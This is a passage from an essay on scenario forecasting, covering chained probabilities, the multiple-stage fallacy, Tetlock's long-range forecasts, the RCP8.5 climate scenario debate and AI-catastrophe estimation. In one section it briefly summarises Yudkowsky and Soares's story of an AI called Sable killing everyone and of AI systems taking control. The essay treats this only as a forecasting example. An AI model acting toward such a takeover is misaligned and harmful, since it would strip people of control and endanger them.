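| 1 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 54% | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 91% |
| 20 | 50% | 51% | 83% |

If each step in a ten-step scenario is 90% likely to be right, the scenario has the right ending about 55% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Even that overstates its reliability, because all ten steps are right only 35% of the time. The other 20 percentage points come from errors that happen to cancel. A scenario that reaches the right ending after two wrong steps would still mislead anyone who planned for the steps in between.

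The model leaves out a lot, so it is useful mainly for showing how much the quality of each link matters. It allows only two answers, and with ten equally likely outcomes, confidence would fall towards 10% instead of 50%. It also treats errors as independent, although an author with a mistaken theory of politics will probably get several political steps wrong. Finally, it assumes that everything the economist knows about the last question comes through the chain, but she might have direct evidence, such as a poll on machine taxes.

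The most important omission is that a result may not depend much on how events began. A model can allow for this if a yes leads to another yes with probability *a*, and a no leads to a yes with probability *b*. Each link then multiplies the influence of the first answer by *a* − *b*, and the chance of a yes approaches *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.90, the first answer has almost no influence after two links, but the chance of a yes settles at about 95%. The economist can predict the outcome without predicting the steps, because nearly every sequence of steps leads to it. Hanson's wage argument has this form, since its conclusion doesn't depend on which em programmer copies itself first.

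A longer time horizon can even raise confidence in a claim that something will happen at least once. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63%.

### From the scenario to the actual future

All of these probabilities assume that a scenario happens, so finding a claim's overall probability requires the same weighting as the earlier risk of a collapse in wages. If the scenario has a 10% chance, and a claim is 70% likely inside it and 20% likely outside it, the claim's overall probability is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.25. A minister who takes the 70% as the overall probability would overestimate it by nearly three times.

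Most of the 25% comes from outside the scenario. If the economist's further work raised the 70% to 100%, the overall figure would rise by only three points, to 28%. If she found that the claim was 30% likely outside the scenario instead of 20%, the overall figure would rise by nine points. Without any outside figure, the minister can conclude from the 70% only that the overall probability is between 7% and 97%.

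Scenario authors rarely provide this second number, probably because it requires them to consider all the futures they left out. The figure inside the scenario becomes more useful if the defining assumption starts to come true, because the claim's overall probability then moves towards 70%. If the claim comes true before anyone knows whether the assumption holds, the probability of the scenario rises from 10% to 0.07 ÷ 0.25, or 28%.

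### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for essays on the future of AI. It lists ten things that must all go right by 2043 for AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have gone right.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
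|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Vastly more chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
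| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

The multiplication is valid because the probability that A, B and C all happen equals the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given both. The argument can fail only if some of the steps are unnecessary or some of the numbers are wrong.

Small errors in the probabilities also multiply, so they can change the result a great deal. Halving the chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the result to 12%, thirty times the original. Few people could say confidently which set of ten probabilities is better. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a long list of requirements gives a low answer by construction, but they argue that the requirements are real.

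One commenter in the forum discussion, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, disputes two of these steps. The commenter argues that if physical work is especially hard to automate, AI will probably automate research first, and that research will then automate the physical work. Robots would then follow from the earlier steps and not be a separate requirement. The commenter also expects AI to transform the economy long before it can learn as quickly as a person, which would make the second step unnecessary. Removing the second and fourth steps raises the result from 0.4% to only 1.7%. The 16% estimate for running costs lowers the result more than either of those steps.

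The last five steps are also easy to misread as conditional on the first five. If the first five have all happened by 2043, no war or ban prevented them, so the chance of derailment given those steps should be close to zero. Multiplying the figures makes sense only if the first five assume that nothing derails the work and the last five correct for that assumption. Read this way, the last five imply a 62% chance of derailment before 2043, which readers can compare with how often wars, pandemics and depressions have held back whole industries.

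### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks this way of reasoning is so unreliable that nobody should use it. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes his main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

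Suppose, as an invented example, that Trump has a 10% chance of being a strong candidate, who passes each stage with 95% probability, and a 90% chance of being a weak one, who passes each with 45%. Before the race, his chance of passing any given stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 50%, as Silver estimated. But his chance of passing all six is 8%, not the 2% given by multiplying six 50% chances together, because a candidate who keeps passing is probably strong. After four stages, the chance that he is strong has risen from 10% to 69%, and he has a 68% chance of passing the last two.

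Silver knew about conditional probability, so he probably went wrong because it is hard to imagine how much we would change our minds after four surprises that haven't happened yet. Arbital lists several other problems. There may be more than one way to reach a stage, or a way to skip it. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that Silver had expected in the sixth. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

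Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death so that someone might later revive them) would work. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is the best defence of the method. His probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, as he had explained in a footnote. The chemicals used in freezing are so toxic that he gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance, so he saw scanning the brain and simulating it as the only serious route. He had also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. But he admits that his first version contained too many categories of "other" problems, which together came to a 75% chance of failure.

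Kaufman thinks the method is usually a good one, because it makes people consider each step and guards against overoptimistic plans. As evidence, he notes that companies routinely use it to estimate what share of visitors to a website will buy something. This works because companies can calculate the conditional probabilities from records of how many visitors went from one page to the next. Silver had to imagine his probabilities, since nobody has records of how often cheap robots follow cheap AI.

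People allegedly make the opposite error too, failing to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events and so overestimating the chance of getting through all of it. They may even rate a detailed story as more likely than part of it. Van Gelder (2016) suggests in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that Yudkowsky's argument may help to explain this. In everyday life, someone who has got through five stages is often likely to get through the sixth, so a habit of not multiplying may work fairly well unless the events really are independent.

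Breaking a forecast into steps can also reveal disagreements that the final probability hides, an advantage that Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't undermine. Imagine that in 1997 one forecaster gave the North Korean state a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it did. Another gave it a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the weapons if it did. Both would put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea at 18%, despite disagreeing sharply about both steps.

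### Many routes to one end

Yudkowsky has written a detailed scenario himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and include a story in which an AI called Sable does so. They don't claim the story is likely. They set it in the near future because that was easier to write, and they point out that every detail is another chance for it to be wrong.

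Yudkowsky and Soares defend the story as one of many routes to the same end. In another version, someone might discover how to make AI learn continuously. Language models might instead stall for ten years until a new algorithm replaced them. Or AI might progress steadily without a breakthrough, with people relying on it more and more, until AI systems could take control if they tried. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to write ten such stories, or a hundred. They think an outcome is easy to predict when nearly all routes lead to it, even if no one can predict the route.

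This is the case with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.90, and the logic is sound. If a hundred routes each have a 1% chance and 90% of the futures on each end in disaster, disaster is 90% likely, although any particular story is almost certainly wrong. To rebut the book, a critic therefore has to show that a substantial share of the routes lead to something other than disaster, not just that the Sable story is improbable.

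However, extra routes add little confidence if they all depend on the same premise. All three alternatives assume that people will not learn in time how to make such an AI want what they want. If that premise has a 60% chance of being true, and disaster follows in 95% of futures where it holds and 10% of those where it doesn't, the overall chance of disaster is 61%, however many stories Yudkowsky and Soares write. They seem to accept this, because they rest their case on the general arguments in the first part of the book. They also invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and predict that it will need an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The challenge is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares have also decided what counts as unrealistic.

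A pessimist can make disaster look nearly certain by adding routes to it, just as a sceptic can make AI look nearly impossible by adding steps, through the multiple-stage fallacy. If an author lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For either kind of list, the reader should ask how the items depend on one another, and whether the author would have given the same overall probability before dividing it up.

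### What long-range forecasts have achieved

There is little evidence on how fast accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that he could score, and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 that didn't define "reliable". Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and usually nobody had planned to check the results. He also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, so he could not tell a skilful forecast from an easy one.

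Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it also had problems. For example, someone forecast in 1975 which antennas would be at three deep-space stations in 1985. The antennas were already there in 1972, so the study marked the forecast as wrong by thirteen years.

The best data came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the notes to the article, which Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser reports results from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast world events, mostly a few months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the right side of it. The best forecasters did much better than chance at that range, and were about as accurate as they were four months ahead. In an earlier Tetlock study, experts' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two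 years ahead and 13% at longer range, mostly three to five years. Muehlhauser thinks this drop is smaller than Tetlock's description of it as a decline towards chance suggests, but the experts' accuracy was low even at the shorter range.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts with much longer horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasts covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change or which regions would secede. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

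| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate columns show the score a forecaster would get by giving every country the same probability, the share of cases in which the event happened. No one could have known that share in advance, so beating this score is an achievement. The nuclear experts beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. On borders, experts did no better than other educated people.

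Part of the rise in error occurs because more events happen in 25 years than in five. A measure less affected by this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A follow-up by Tetlock and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), reports that the nuclear experts' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25. The other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89 on nuclear questions, and scores for forecasts about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

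We can compare these figures roughly with the chain model by treating every five years as a link. If each link were 90% reliable, the advantage over guessing would shrink by a fifth every five years. The border forecasts' score would then have fallen from 0.86 to about 0.65, and the nuclear experts' from 0.98 to 0.70. Both scores stayed higher than that, and the nuclear experts' hardly declined. But the forecasters answered each question without reasoning through a sequence of events, so the results are better evidence about single claims than about the later events in a scenario.

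Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's view that a forecast's accuracy depends on how regular the causes are. Building a nuclear bomb requires a few well-understood things, including the technical means and leaders who think it worth the sanctions, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Treisman also gives the effect of economic development on democracy as an example of something easier to predict in the long run than in the short run. This suggests that the accuracy of a claim in a scenario depends less on its date than on whether its causes are few and stable.

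The study is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear experts. They spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of answers were zero. The questions were deliberately about things that change slowly, and the period turned out to be calm. The paper also extended the curves and found that border forecasts would be no better than 50–50 guesses after a little over fifty years, while nuclear experts would still beat such guesses after a hundred. Beating 50–50 guesses is a low standard for rare events, since always predicting that borders will stay the same also does so at 25 years, with a score of 0.23.

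Surprises could also have reversed the result. The nuclear experts gave a lower chance of nuclear war than other people did, so they scored better when no war occurred. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' Brier score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

### The future as a cloud

Some people who study AI reject detailed scenarios for a more basic reason. They see the future as a wide range of possibilities that gets harder to describe the further ahead they look. They think a story with dates is misleading however carefully its author qualifies it, because it suggests confidence in one model of events. Defenders of scenario forecasting reply that they see the future the same way. They write stories because people reason better about something specific, and because writing one sometimes reveals that a view depends on something implausible.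 For example, someone who expects AI to take power quickly without a violent takeover may find that they can't describe how it would happen.

The chain model supports the cloud view for particular paths, since little confidence remains after ten steps, even if each is fairly reliable. But Tetlock's results suggest that some outcomes are easier to predict than the paths to them. In 1988 and 1997, experts gave Pakistan and North Korea more than a 70% chance of openly becoming nuclear powers within 25 years, and gave Taiwan 1%. They were right about all three without predicting the wars, elections and sanctions in between. They were less successful with Iran, which they gave a 52% chance.

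A transformative future is harder to forecast because it has few precedents and may change the patterns that forecasters rely on. By contrast, the nuclear experts in 1988 could study four decades of weapons programmes, both successful and abandoned, to learn what a country needed to build a bomb and why some governments stopped.

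## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Tetlock's nuclear experts gave a probability for each country, so others could score them twenty-five years later. Most scenario authors give no probabilities, and many think doing so would be a mistake. The longest argument about this concerns the emissions scenarios used in climate science. Thousands of researchers have worked with those scenarios, and part of the period they cover has already passed, so they are fairly good evidence of what happens when authors leave probabilities out.

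### Why many authors refuse

Ramirez and colleagues hold that people need scenario planning when they can't judge what is probable. Under such deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on a model of the system or on the probabilities, and giving a number would create a false impression of knowledge. Climate policy adds another difficulty because future emissions depend on what governments decide, and a government may decide differently once it has read the forecast.

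Probabilities may also draw readers' attention to one scenario. If the labour economist gives her four scenarios 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, a busy minister will probably read only the first and plan for it. The set then works as a point forecast, which the economist wanted to avoid.

Finally, an exact storyline contains so many details that its probability is close to zero. Accurate probabilities for four such storylines would add up to almost zero, and a minister could not use them to compare one storyline with another.

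### The weights people use anyway

People who use scenarios to make spending decisions usually give them implicit probabilities, even when the scenarios come without any. Suppose a coastal town has two scenarios, one with a small rise in sea level and one with a large rise. A higher sea wall costs an extra £20 million and would prevent £200 million of damage if the large rise happens. On average costs alone, the higher wall is worth building if the large rise has more than a 10% chance. A council that chooses the lower wall on this basis is acting as if the chance were below 10%. It could avoid using probabilities by following a different rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

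If the council never states the weight it gives a scenario, nobody can compare that weight with the evidence or score it later. The roads department next door may be using a weight of 40% without either noticing the difference. Readers who see four scenarios printed side by side may also assume that each has a 25% chance, which the authors probably never meant.

So we should compare stated weights with hidden ones. Stated weights can be bad, but other people can at least argue with them.

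### A probability belongs to a region

The objection about near-zero probabilities applies to a single detailed story, but not to the group of similar futures it represents. Nobody can usefully estimate the chance that the average wage in 2045 will be exactly $7.43 an hour, but an economist can estimate the chance that it will be below $10. The futures with wages below $10 form a group, and a story about a particular government and its tax on machines is one example from it. For the probabilities to add up to 100%, the groups must not overlap and must cover every possible future, if necessary with a group for everything else.

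A scenario's probability depends on the range of outcomes it covers. If an author gives wages below $10 a 20% chance, she might give wages below $15 a 30% chance, and the same story would illustrate both. A percentage printed beside a story's title therefore means little until the author states the range.

Emissions scenarios are unusually good at separating a story from the region of outcomes it illustrates. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren 2026) sets out the newest scenarios for climate models. (CMIP is a project in which modelling groups around the world run the same simulations.) The models need figures for emissions and land use, and many different societies could produce similar figures, so Van Vuuren treats the storylines as illustrative. The story behind the highest-emissions scenario has changed from a rich world growing quickly on fossil fuels to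 a fragmented world of rival blocs. Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the modellers found both stories gave similar emissions, and chose the fragmented world because it would have more trouble adapting.

### The exchange of 2001

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities. Its authors considered all the scenarios equally sound. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal Nature, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes and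 not guess which was most likely.

Some users of scenarios need probabilities and others don't, which resolves much of the disagreement. A physicist can study how ice sheets respond to very high emissions without knowing how likely those emissions are, but a town council deciding on a sea wall needs to know. The IPCC wrote for both kinds of user but kept publishing scenarios without probabilities, which suits the physicist.

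### How the worst case became "business as usual"

Researchers developed the next set of four pathways around 2011. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra energy trapped by 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In this pathway, annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold.

*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that the developers of RCP8.5 chose it from around the 90th percentile of the baselines (scenarios with no new climate policy) then available. Other baselines were equally plausible and had much lower emissions, some as low as RCP4.5, the second-lowest of the four pathways. The percentile ranks RCP8.5 among published model runs, which are not a random sample of possible futures, so it did not mean that emissions had a 90% chance of staying lower.

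Many users read RCP8.5 as a forecast. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, notes that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies focused on it, and that people often called it "business as usual". Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) found the label in both scientific and popular writing. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

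This is strong evidence against the claim that leaving out probabilities keeps users from fixating on one case, since they fixated on one that its developers had chosen as extreme. If the developers had written "we think emissions this high have roughly a one-in-ten chance without new policy," they might have been wrong, but few readers could then have mistaken the pathway for the expected result.

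The energy researchers Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, which assumed that some coal would be turned into vehicle fuel. The best-known criticism is *Emissions*, a comment in Nature by Hausfather and Peters (2020). It asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

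Not every climate scientist welcomed this. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, pointed out that a Wall Street Journal opinion article highly dismissive of the need for rapid cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. That is a reason to explain a probability carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the probability is right. On the blog RealClimate, Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive". He may have been right about the physics, since a model gives the same results under any name. But the scenario came without a probability, and people choosing between sea walls had been using its name to judge how likely it was.

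### What actual emissions could settle

Other researchers defended RCP8.5. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reported that the pathway matched total emissions to date within 1% and was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

A close match with emissions to date supports a scenario less than it seems to, because pathways that start together take years to separate, and running totals separate more slowly than annual figures. If one pathway's annual emissions climb steadily to 10% above another's over fifteen years, the totals for those years differ by only about 5%. When critics repeated the comparison with the next generation of scenarios, two middle scenarios matched near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

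The mid-century comparison is more informative but less clear. The International Energy Agency projected emissions based only on policies already in place. By 2050, RCP8.5 was about 235 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide above that projection and RCP4.5 was about 386 billion below it, so RCP8.5 was closer. Neither comparison tests the second half of the century, when RCP8.5 depends on enormous growth in coal.

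The trend has since moved away from the top pathway. Hausfather and colleagues recall that when RCP8.5 appeared, emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive, so continued growth did not seem far-fetched. Coal use then levelled off, and solar power, wind power and batteries became cheap. Actual emissions have contradicted the lowest scenarios more directly. SSP1-1.9, the most ambitious of its generation, required a rapid fall in emissions from 2020 that did not happen.

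### What the newest scenarios changed

Van Vuuren calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends. Hausfather ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model to show the size of the change.

| Highest scenario | Published | Warming by 2100, with 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
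| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | Late 2010s | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| CMIP7 High | 2026 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

The new set has seven scenarios, named after their emissions. It no longer includes a world without climate policy. Medium keeps 2025 policies unchanged and reaches 2.9°C of warming, while High assumes governments roll policies back. Van Vuuren warns that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium is not the most likely outcome.

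Hausfather and colleagues conclude that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. They compare the average of the old baselines, about 3.5°C, with the new Medium scenario, 2.8°C in their preliminary figures. RCP8.5 is 1.7°C warmer than Medium, so the other 1°C of that gap comes from having started with an unlikely case rather than from progress. They admit that nobody can know the true baseline. Their estimate also weights the old model runs equally, and nobody had justified those weights. If the old scenarios had carried probabilities, we could compare expected warming then and now.

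Van Vuuren still gives no probabilities. Some researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but in Van Vuuren's view these require choices and subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. A second obstacle is that all seven scenarios assume climate change itself does no damage to farming or the economy, so that researchers who study the damage don't count it twice. Nobody expects this to be true, least of all in the High scenario. A scenario that includes a false assumption can't have a useful probability, though its range of emissions can have one.

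But the rules for the set already contain judgements about probability. Every scenario has to be plausible, which Van Vuuren defines as having a "non-negligible likelihood". The High scenario has to be as high as plausible and the Very Low scenario as low as plausible, and Van Vuuren expects people to consider both less likely than the scenarios between them. Readers aren't given a figure for the minimum likelihood or for how much less likely the two extremes would be.

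AEI's *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On* is right to complain that nobody formally assessed plausibility before choosing the highest plausible scenario. But its accusation that the field wants the most extreme scenario it can get is hard to reconcile with the largest downward revision in four generations of scenarios. The lack of a plausibility assessment makes it hard to interpret a change that Pielke (2026) describes in *The Retreat Continues*, which compares the placeholder figures published in April with the final ones. Cumulative fossil emissions in the High scenario fell from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes (21%), while the scenario's verbal definition stayed the same. Van Vuuren had said the final figures would depend on further model runs, but a reader can't tell which total is at the upper limit of what is plausible.

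Pielke also lists SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the old scenarios, among those now ruled implausible. That would follow if High is the upper limit, since emissions in SSP3-7.0 are about a third higher. But Van Vuuren acknowledges that the future may fall outside the whole range. An insurer would want to know whether the chance of that is 10% or 0.1%.

Users have begun to assign their own weights to the scenarios. Pielke proposes treating the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as the new reference case, and warns that some people will ignore the warning about the High scenario. President Trump said the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong, treating RCP8.5, a scenario, as a projection.

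The missing weights matter because climate scientists give probabilities within each scenario. A simple skewed curve fitted to Hausfather's ranges puts the chance of at least 4°C by 2100 at about 14% in High, 4% in Medium and almost zero in Low. If a planner gives the regions around these three scenarios weights of 10%, 50% and 40%, the overall chance is 0.10 × 14% + 0.50 × 4%, or 3.4%. Changing the weights to 30%, 50% and 20% nearly doubles it to 6.2%, with no change in the climate science.

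An unlikely scenario can still be worth studying. In the preliminary figures, the High scenario reaches roughly the old RCP8.5 level of warming by 2150, and the effects of that much heat are the same regardless of which emissions cause it.

### Too narrow a range

In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, made the more basic criticism that detailed storylines without probabilities make analysts consider too narrow a range of outcomes. Adding detail makes a story seem more likely to most people, a claim that psychologists have tested in experiments. Detail also makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same result. An analyst who has spent months on how coal could produce high emissions may never consider what else could produce them. Morgan and Keith noted that past energy projections had been systematically overconfident.

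They would start from the quantity that a decision depends on and estimate probabilities for ranges of it. Suppose the labour economist has written two stories, in which the average wage ends at $15 and at $40 an hour, and treats these as the limits. A colleague then asks what could push the wage below $15 or above $40. She thinks of several ways each could happen, and estimates a 15% chance that it ends below $15 and a 10% chance that it ends above $40. By her estimates, the range between her two stories has only a 75% chance of containing the actual wage.

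Emissions scenarios support this argument only in part. Actual emissions so far have stayed between the highest and lowest pathways, and the published range turned out too wide at the top. Users narrowed it by running study after study on a single pathway. Morgan and Keith's remedy would have helped with that too, because assigning probabilities to ranges would have shown the total probability of the futures those studies left out.

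### Questions that tell scenarios apart

In 2020 Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with short-term forecasting. Planners first write scenarios for the distant future. For each scenario, they work out what people should see in the next year or two if events are heading that way, and turn this into a cluster of precise questions. Forecasters give probabilities for the answers, and planners use both the forecasts and the eventual answers to judge which scenario is becoming more likely. This method lets planners imagine distant futures while still producing forecasts that can be scored.

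The labour economist could do this with three regions for 2045. Her one indicator could be whether the cost of running a machine falls below $15 an hour by the end of next year.

| Future in 2045 | Weight now | Chance of the fall in cost | Weight if it happens | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do most jobs | 20% | 70% | 44% | 9% |
| Machines do about half | 50% | 30% | 47% | 51% |
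| Machines do few jobs | 30% | 10% | 9% | 40% |

To get the new weights, she multiplies each present weight by the chance in the next column, which gives 14%, 15% and 3%. These add up to 32%, the overall chance that the cost falls that far. If the cost does fall that far, each future's new weight is its share of the 32%, so the first rises to 14 ÷ 32, or 44%. If the cost stays higher, she multiplies by the chances of that instead, and the first weight drops to 9%.

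The indicator is useful because its probability differs so much between the futures. If the chances in the third column were 72%, 70% and 68%, the same fall in cost would raise the first weight only from 20% to 21%. Total emissions up to 2020 were a weak indicator in this sense, since several pathways predicted nearly the same figure. The economist also has to avoid counting evidence twice. A fall in the price of machine parts would provide some of the same information as the fall in running costs, so she should ask how likely it is in each future given that the running cost has already fallen.

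The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has looked for a systematic way to find strong indicators. Its researchers ask an expert about a distant outcome, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The expert names an earlier event that would change their probability estimate a lot, then says what would matter next if that event happened and if it didn't. The result is a branching set of questions called a conditional tree. One simple measure of a question's value is how far its answer will move the estimate on average. The economist's strong indicator would move the estimate for the first future by an average of about 15 percentage points, and the weak one by about 1.

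In the institute's test on AI risk, skilled forecasters found the questions from the trees more informative on average than popular questions from forecasting websites. But only a handful of forecasters judged the questions, and they had to predict how much an answer would change their minds. Nate Silver's forecast about Trump shows how difficult it is to predict this.

The institute also gives a panel of AI experts short scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asks them to predict what share of the panel will later choose each as the closest to reality. This neatly turns each scenario into a region of possible futures, because every future is closest to one of the three and none has to match a scenario in every detail. However, a future that resembles none of them still counts towards one. If AI transforms software and changes little else, panelists might reasonably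 disagree about which scenario to choose.

### Pricing a catastrophe

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. Underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat with new accounts.

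American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to imagine a car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and spreads radioactive caesium, which the wind carries north-east. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The scenario specifies the corner and the wind because they determine which insured buildings the caesium reaches.

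The government asked only what the bomb would cost if it exploded. Carpenter and colleagues would also estimate how often to expect such an event. Their basic model adds up losses of random size from events that occur at random times. If underwriters expect a certain type of AI accident once in 200 years, with an average loss of $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who relies only on past events would estimate that loss as zero until the first accident. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to restrain pessimists too, since an underwriter can give a frightening but far-fetched story a very low probability.

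They show mathematically that, under their assumptions, the process gives better estimates than relying on history alone. Their analysis also favours detailed causal accounts and keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. That independence seems wise, since a team that has spent weeks developing a disaster scenario may come to think it more likely than it is.

The underwriters would still have to decide what range of events each story represents. The bomb on that corner at eleven o'clock on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so they would have to price radioactive bombs in large cities in general. If another team writes the same story for Chicago, pricing it separately would count the same risk twice. Underwriters also normally set prices from past claims, and for an AI catastrophe they would have none. Their estimates might be no more accurate than anyone else's,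 but they would be on record, and the people relying on them could ask how the underwriters reached them.

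## How accurate have detailed scenarios been?

Few people have compared a detailed scenario with what later happened. The best-studied cases are a 1967 list of expected inventions, a 1972 computer model of the world economy, and two recent AI scenarios led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The accuracy score for each varies widely with the scoring method.

### What fair scoring needs

The author has to specify the claims in advance, including how they will be measured. "Machines will transform work" is almost impossible to prove wrong, so the author needs a claim more like "machines will do half of all paid work by 2036, according to the national labour survey". An author who picks the survey afterwards can usually find one that supports the claim.

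The scorer also needs a rule for near misses. Suppose the labour economist makes that prediction in 2026 and machines first do half of paid work in 2038. A yes-or-no scorer marks her wrong, just as if it had never happened. A scorer who measures pace would find that ten years of predicted change took twelve, so events moved at 83% of the predicted speed. Measuring pace is more informative for gradual changes, but it assumes that events are following the course she predicted and differ only in speed. It is no use for an election, and it gives a generous score to an author whose main claim was the date.

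A score also means little without a comparison. Anyone who has predicted faster computers since 1967 has been right nearly every year, but that doesn't show skill. Ideally, the scorer compares the predictions with what informed people expected at the time. If those expectations are unknown, a simple rule such as "nothing will change" gives a minimum to beat.

The last problem is that people remember the successes. If a hundred people each write a scenario, and each has a 3% chance of matching events closely by luck, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. Readers will hear about that one ten years later. A scorer can avoid this bias by choosing which authors to score before the results are in, or by ignoring the famous success and scoring the same author's next attempt.

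### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

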